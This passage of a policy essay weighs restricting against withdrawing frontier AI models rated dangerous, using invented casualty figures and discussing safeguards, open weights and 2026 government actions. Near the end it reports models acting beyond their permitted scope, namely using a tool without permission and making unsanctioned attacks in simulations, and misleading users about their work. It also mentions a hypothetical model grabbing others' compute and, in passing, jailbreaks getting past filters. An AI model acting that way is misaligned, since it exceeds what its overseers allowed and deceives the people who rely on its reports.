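Some invented numbers show how the three premises interact. Suppose that without safeguards, there would be a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of someone using a particular model in an attack that kills a million people. That is 1,000 expected deaths a year. Suppose also that 80% of these attackers would succeed with another tool if they couldn't use this model. The model then adds only 200 expected deaths a year, because the other 800 would be expected even without it.

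If safeguards stop 90% of the attackers, restriction averts 180 of the 200 deaths, and withdrawal would avert the other 20. The table shows how these figures change with the strength of the safeguards, and how they change if attackers have no other tool to switch to.

| Attackers stopped by safeguards | Restriction averts (80% switch) | Withdrawal averts in addition (80% switch) | Restriction averts (none switch) | Withdrawal averts in addition (none switch) |
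|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 500 | 500 |
| 90% | 180 | 20 | 900 | 100 |
| 99% | 198 | 2 | 990 | 10 |

The case for withdrawal depends heavily on how well the safeguards work. If they stop half the attackers instead of 90%, withdrawal saves five times as many lives. It also saves five times as many if nobody can switch to another model, which could happen if every developer withdrew its comparable models at the same time.

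With safeguards that are 90% effective and an 80% switching rate, withdrawal is justified only if the benefits lost each year are worth less than preventing 20 deaths. At an assumed $10 million per death prevented, the threshold is $200 million a year. In June 2026, Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". If a model has 200 million users, the threshold is $1 per user per year, and many users would probably pay more than that to keep it. With safeguards that are 50% effective and no switching, the threshold rises to $25 per user per year.

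When a model is withdrawn, though, users lose only the benefits that its replacement doesn't provide. If attackers can easily find a substitute, most customers probably can too. Easy switching therefore makes withdrawal by one company ineffective but also means that users lose little, and much of the loss falls on the developer.

An average also may not show how bad the worst outcome is. Many people would reasonably give more priority to preventing a single attack that kills a million people than to preventing the same number of deaths spread over many years. But if safeguards block 90% of attackers, and 80% of those who can't use the model switch to something else, withdrawing the model would reduce the yearly chance of such an attack only from 8.2 to 8 in 10,000.

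### The case for restriction

Companies wrote their thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. If crossing a threshold meant withdrawal, they would have a strong reason not to admit that a model had crossed it, as Williams and Freund observed of Anthropic's old policy. This is a good argument against automatic withdrawal, but it doesn't show that the safeguards are sufficient, since a company may have chosen too mild a response for models that cross its threshold.

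Uplift is also unproven in biology, where the one large laboratory trial found no clear benefit to beginners. In cybersecurity the models' abilities are real, but defenders use them too, and organisations that protect important systems lost access to Mythos 5 in the June 2026 shutdown.

Some biosecurity specialists have endorsed restriction as a precaution. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, Nikki Teran, a consultant to the security organisation NTI, praised OpenAI for treating the system as High without definitive evidence and recommended that other developers do the same. But she said the real test would be how the protections performed in practice, including how well they resisted jailbreaks and how quickly OpenAI could stop an attacker.

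*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), by researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is the most detailed plan for graded responses. It describes five kinds of action a developer can take on a deployed model. The developer can limit who uses the model, how often they use it, what they may use it for, or what the model can do, or it can shut the model down. The paper recommends a low threshold for gentle measures such as filtering answers, and a high one for shutdown.

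The main reason O'Brien and colleagues give is that shutdown harms users. It can break products customers have built on a model, and in some industries an interruption could lead to deaths. They therefore want developers to arrange fallbacks with critical customers in advance, such as an older model, ordinary software or human operators. They also worry that a company that shuts down a model for safety will fall behind less careful competitors.

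In one of their examples, a developer has evidence that someone is using its model to design a dangerous new pathogen. They suggest that the developer keep the model running only for safety-critical customers and move everyone else to the previous version until it fixes the problem. Most users would lose access to the model, but the developer would be acting on evidence of misuse, which is much stronger than a failure to rule out an ability.

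O'Brien and colleagues also describe a situation that calls for withdrawing a model completely. Attackers use a leaked open-weight model to find ways past a stronger model's filters faster than the developer can close them. The developer considers keeping access for approved customers but decides that attackers could break into their accounts. It already knew the model was powerful, and withdraws it because the safeguards have failed.

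If the threshold for shutdown is high, a developer may wait too long. O'Brien and colleagues fear that companies will become less willing to remove models as customers grow dependent on them. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline after 16 hours because of its toxic messages, and Meta removed its science model Galactica after three days because it produced false information. Neither had been available long enough for many customers to rely on it, whereas a model that thousands of businesses have used for a year would be much harder to remove.

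A later paper, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), adds that developers need to set thresholds for these responses. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have detailed thresholds for adding safeguards, but no comparable published threshold for shutting down a model already in use. Until they have one, a developer can easily follow a graded response without ever withdrawing a model.

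### The case for withdrawal

The simplest argument for withdrawal is that nobody can undo a mass killing, while a company can restore a withdrawn model in a few days. As in the June 2026 case, this argument supports a short suspension much better than a permanent withdrawal.

Developers also have an interest in finding their own products safe. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, argues that no private company should decide whether a potentially dangerous model is safe enough for the public. He credits OpenAI for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, but points out that some users responded by promising to switch to Anthropic. A company can therefore lose customers by being careful. Jackson wants governments to assess models and decide whether companies may release them.

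*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) raised a related problem, that developers did not appear to have anyone responsible for checking whether their risk management worked. These are good reasons to distrust a developer's favourable conclusion, but they don't show that the opposite is true, and an independent judge might still choose restriction.

The record of broken safeguards is more direct evidence. Safeguards that experts can break may still stop nearly every beginner, but the attackers who get through are likely to be the most skilled. In the invented example, the 10% of attackers who get past the safeguards might pose much more than 10% of the danger. If so, withdrawal would save more lives than the table shows.

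### Few people ask for a named model to go

Calls to withdraw a particular deployed model because of its risk rating are rare. The US government's action against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 comes closest, but it followed a reported jailbreak, and Anthropic had not published a new rating. Jackson warned that models already on the market carried risk, and cited UK AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, but he did not call for OpenAI to withdraw it.

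Even people who want AI development to stop mostly leave existing models alone. A 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. According to Fortune (2023), the letter allowed companies to keep developing and refining existing systems. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) also proposed a moratorium on dangerous development.

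The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers fear that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction, has drafted a much stricter agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban large new training runs but try to "preserve the safe use of existing AI models". However, if an existing model could cause a catastrophe when run, governments would have to control its use as well as further training. The paper predates OpenAI's first Critical rating of a model by ten months. If Astra could cause a catastrophe, the paper's reasoning could support limits on the deployed model, although those limits might still fall short of withdrawal.

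Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an international agency to oversee how people train and run AI systems. The agency could lower the legal limit on computing power, and a low enough limit might force some models out of service because of the computing power they need, regardless of their risk rating.

The campaign group PauseAI (2024) proposes the strictest rule, which would allow deployment only when a model has no dangerous capabilities. GPT-6 Astra would fail that test, as would any other model that had crossed a developer's threshold for dangerous capabilities. But PauseAI doesn't name a model to withdraw in the proposal, or explain whether the rule would apply to models already released.

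### Who has to prove what

The dispute over "cannot rule out" is partly about who should bear the burden of proof. The Future of Life Institute's letter called for safety protocols that would make advanced systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Under that standard, a developer that couldn't rule out its model helping someone build a biological weapon would have to keep the model off the market, unless it could show that its safeguards removed the doubt.

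A good moral argument for putting this burden on developers is that they choose to build the models and profit from them, while the public shares the risk without agreeing to it. Developers also hold most of the evidence. If a government waits for conclusive evidence of danger, that evidence may come from an attack. PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that people facing an uncertain deadline should act as if it were the earliest one possible.

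But almost no frontier model could meet such a strict standard, because tests can't prove that a model lacks an ability. The standard might also exclude the older model that customers would use as a replacement. It works better as a reason to pause the whole industry than as a way of choosing which models to withdraw.

A fairer rule would make the burden of proof depend on whether someone wants to release a model or withdraw it. Before a release, it is reasonable to require the developer to show that its safeguards are adequate, because nobody depends on the product yet. After a release, whoever orders a withdrawal should have to show that it would reduce the danger enough to justify the disruption. Because this rule makes a model harder to remove than to block, it gives companies a reason to launch early. The developer should therefore still have to show after launch that its safeguards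 work, when it has far more data on misuse than anyone else.

In its statement objecting to the June order, Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. It also defended Fable 5 on grounds of marginal risk, claiming that the model's safeguards made its risks comparable to those of models already on the market.

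### If every developer acted together

Joint withdrawal would solve part of the switching problem. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that frontier developers pause together when evaluations find dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that companies should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The question was about development, so the answers don't show that those experts would withdraw a deployed model.

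In the invented example, with safeguards that are 90% effective, joint withdrawal raises the number of expected deaths prevented each year from 20 to 100. It is also more disruptive, because customers would have to fall back on older models instead of moving to an equally good rival, and defenders everywhere would lose the newest tools at once.

The developers could avoid much of that loss by jointly adopting strong safeguards instead of withdrawing their models. If each attacker gave up after failing with one model, safeguards that stopped 90% of attackers would avert 900 of the 1,000 deaths. But an attacker can try several models, so the weakest safeguards in the industry matter as well as the best. If four models each had an independent 90% chance of stopping him, all four would stop him only 66% of the time, leaving about 344 expected deaths that joint withdrawal would prevent.

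Open-weight models limit what any joint withdrawal could achieve, because attackers could keep using copies they had already downloaded. Developers outside the agreement would also catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped development alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A US-China agreement without global enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else did. They are discussing development, but joint withdrawal faces the same problem. It would mainly give defenders time, and its value would depend on how they used it.

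### The view that neither response is justified

President Trump called the developers' claims about the dangers of fast AI progress a hoax, according to Infostart's *Leállították az új AI bevezetését, ijesztő dolgok derültek ki* (2026). The economist Tyler Cowen, who disclosed that he sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Board, was more measured. He wrote in The Free Press that it was debatable how dangerous even a partially jailbroken Fable 5 could be, and that the government's order could cripple AI progress. He objected to the forced shutdown, so his argument counts more against withdrawal than against ordinary safeguards.

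A stronger argument for doing nothing is that a precautionary rating reflects missing evidence, while the filters that follow from it block real biologists doing useful work. Someone who takes this view has to believe that an attack is much less likely than the invented example assumes. If the yearly chance were 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, safeguards that stopped 90% of attackers would avert 1.8 expected deaths a year. At $10 million per death, that is worth $18 million a year, or 9 cents for each of 200 million users. Strict filters could easily cost users more than that.

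So the argument is reasonable for biology in 2025, when the chance of a successful attack might have been that low. It is much harder to defend for cybersecurity in late 2026, when there is good evidence of the models' abilities and of criminal misuse.

### Four kinds of model

Better models have since overtaken Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent, the 2025 models whose ratings began this debate, so an attacker who lost access to either would have many alternatives. If 99% of attackers switched to another model in the invented example, withdrawal would avert only one expected death a year beyond what 90% safeguards already averted. Customers would also lose little, since they have better models too. The best reason to remove an old model is that its safeguards may be out of date and far easier to break, as UK AISI found with the older of two systems it compared. A developer should improve an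 old model's safeguards or retire the model, whatever its original rating.

The case for withdrawal on grounds of misuse is stronger for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, both of which OpenAI rated Critical in cybersecurity. Their abilities are well established, and if UK AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind is right, attackers may have no downloadable equivalent of GPT-6 Astra until early 2027. But UK AISI ran its most alarming tests with the safeguards off, so those tests are poor evidence of what an ordinary customer can do with the product.

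OpenAI has already withheld Astra's most dangerous functions from most users. Vetted specialists were to get wider access so that they could confirm flaws, analyse malicious software and develop ways to detect attacks, according to Standart's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*. On the current evidence, this restriction is better than withdrawing the whole model, which would also stop people using it for office work and research unrelated to hacking. The case for withdrawal would be stronger if someone found a universal jailbreak that OpenAI couldn't fix quickly, because the public could then use the functions meant only for defenders.

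Withdrawal is easier to justify when a model exceeds its authorised scope than when people misuse it, provided the replacement behaves better. If a model damages a customer's system without being instructed to, there may be no attacker who would switch to another tool after the model was withdrawn. Withdrawal would therefore prevent that damage, apart from any harm the replacement did. Safeguards designed to stop malicious users are also less useful against this kind of failure.

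OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra for this reason. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and on telling users what it had done, according to Vanguard's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026). OpenAI had designed the model to keep going when it met an obstacle. Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026) reports that in testing it tried to use a tool or service without proper permission. It was also more likely to mislead users about its work. That combination is especially dangerous because a customer who relied on the model's report might not notice the problem.

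GPT-6 Astra is the harder case, because it was already in service when UK AISI reported its unsanctioned attacks in simulations. Jackson notes that UK AISI's Robert Kirk said Astra attacked even targets it had described as real. But replacing Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol might not have helped. Sol did better than Astra in UK AISI's test but much worse in OpenAI's decoy tests, so it is unclear which model would cause more harm in ordinary use.

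O'Brien and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in another scenario. A model takes over other users' requests so that it has more computing power for its own task, and the staff on duty shut it down without waiting for the chief executive. They check whether an earlier model would do the same before they bring it back.

When the alternative may be no better, limiting what a model can do is safer than replacing it. O'Brien and colleagues include limits on a model's autonomy and its use of outside tools among their milder measures. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, called straying agents "an engineering problem" when his company announced a system to contain them, but he also said that everyone needed to hope he was right. A customer who lets a model run unsupervised in an important system is relying on him to be right.

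O'Brien and colleagues exclude open-weight models from their plan because most of its restrictions would be unenforceable. In the hypothetical example, shutting down the developer's hosted copy would prevent almost no deaths if attackers already had the weights.

Open release also weakens the case for withdrawing closed models of similar ability, because attackers can switch to the open model, even if a different company released it. Since nobody can undo an open release, a finding that the developer "cannot rule out" a catastrophic ability is a much better reason to keep the weights private than to withdraw a closed model that the developer can still control.
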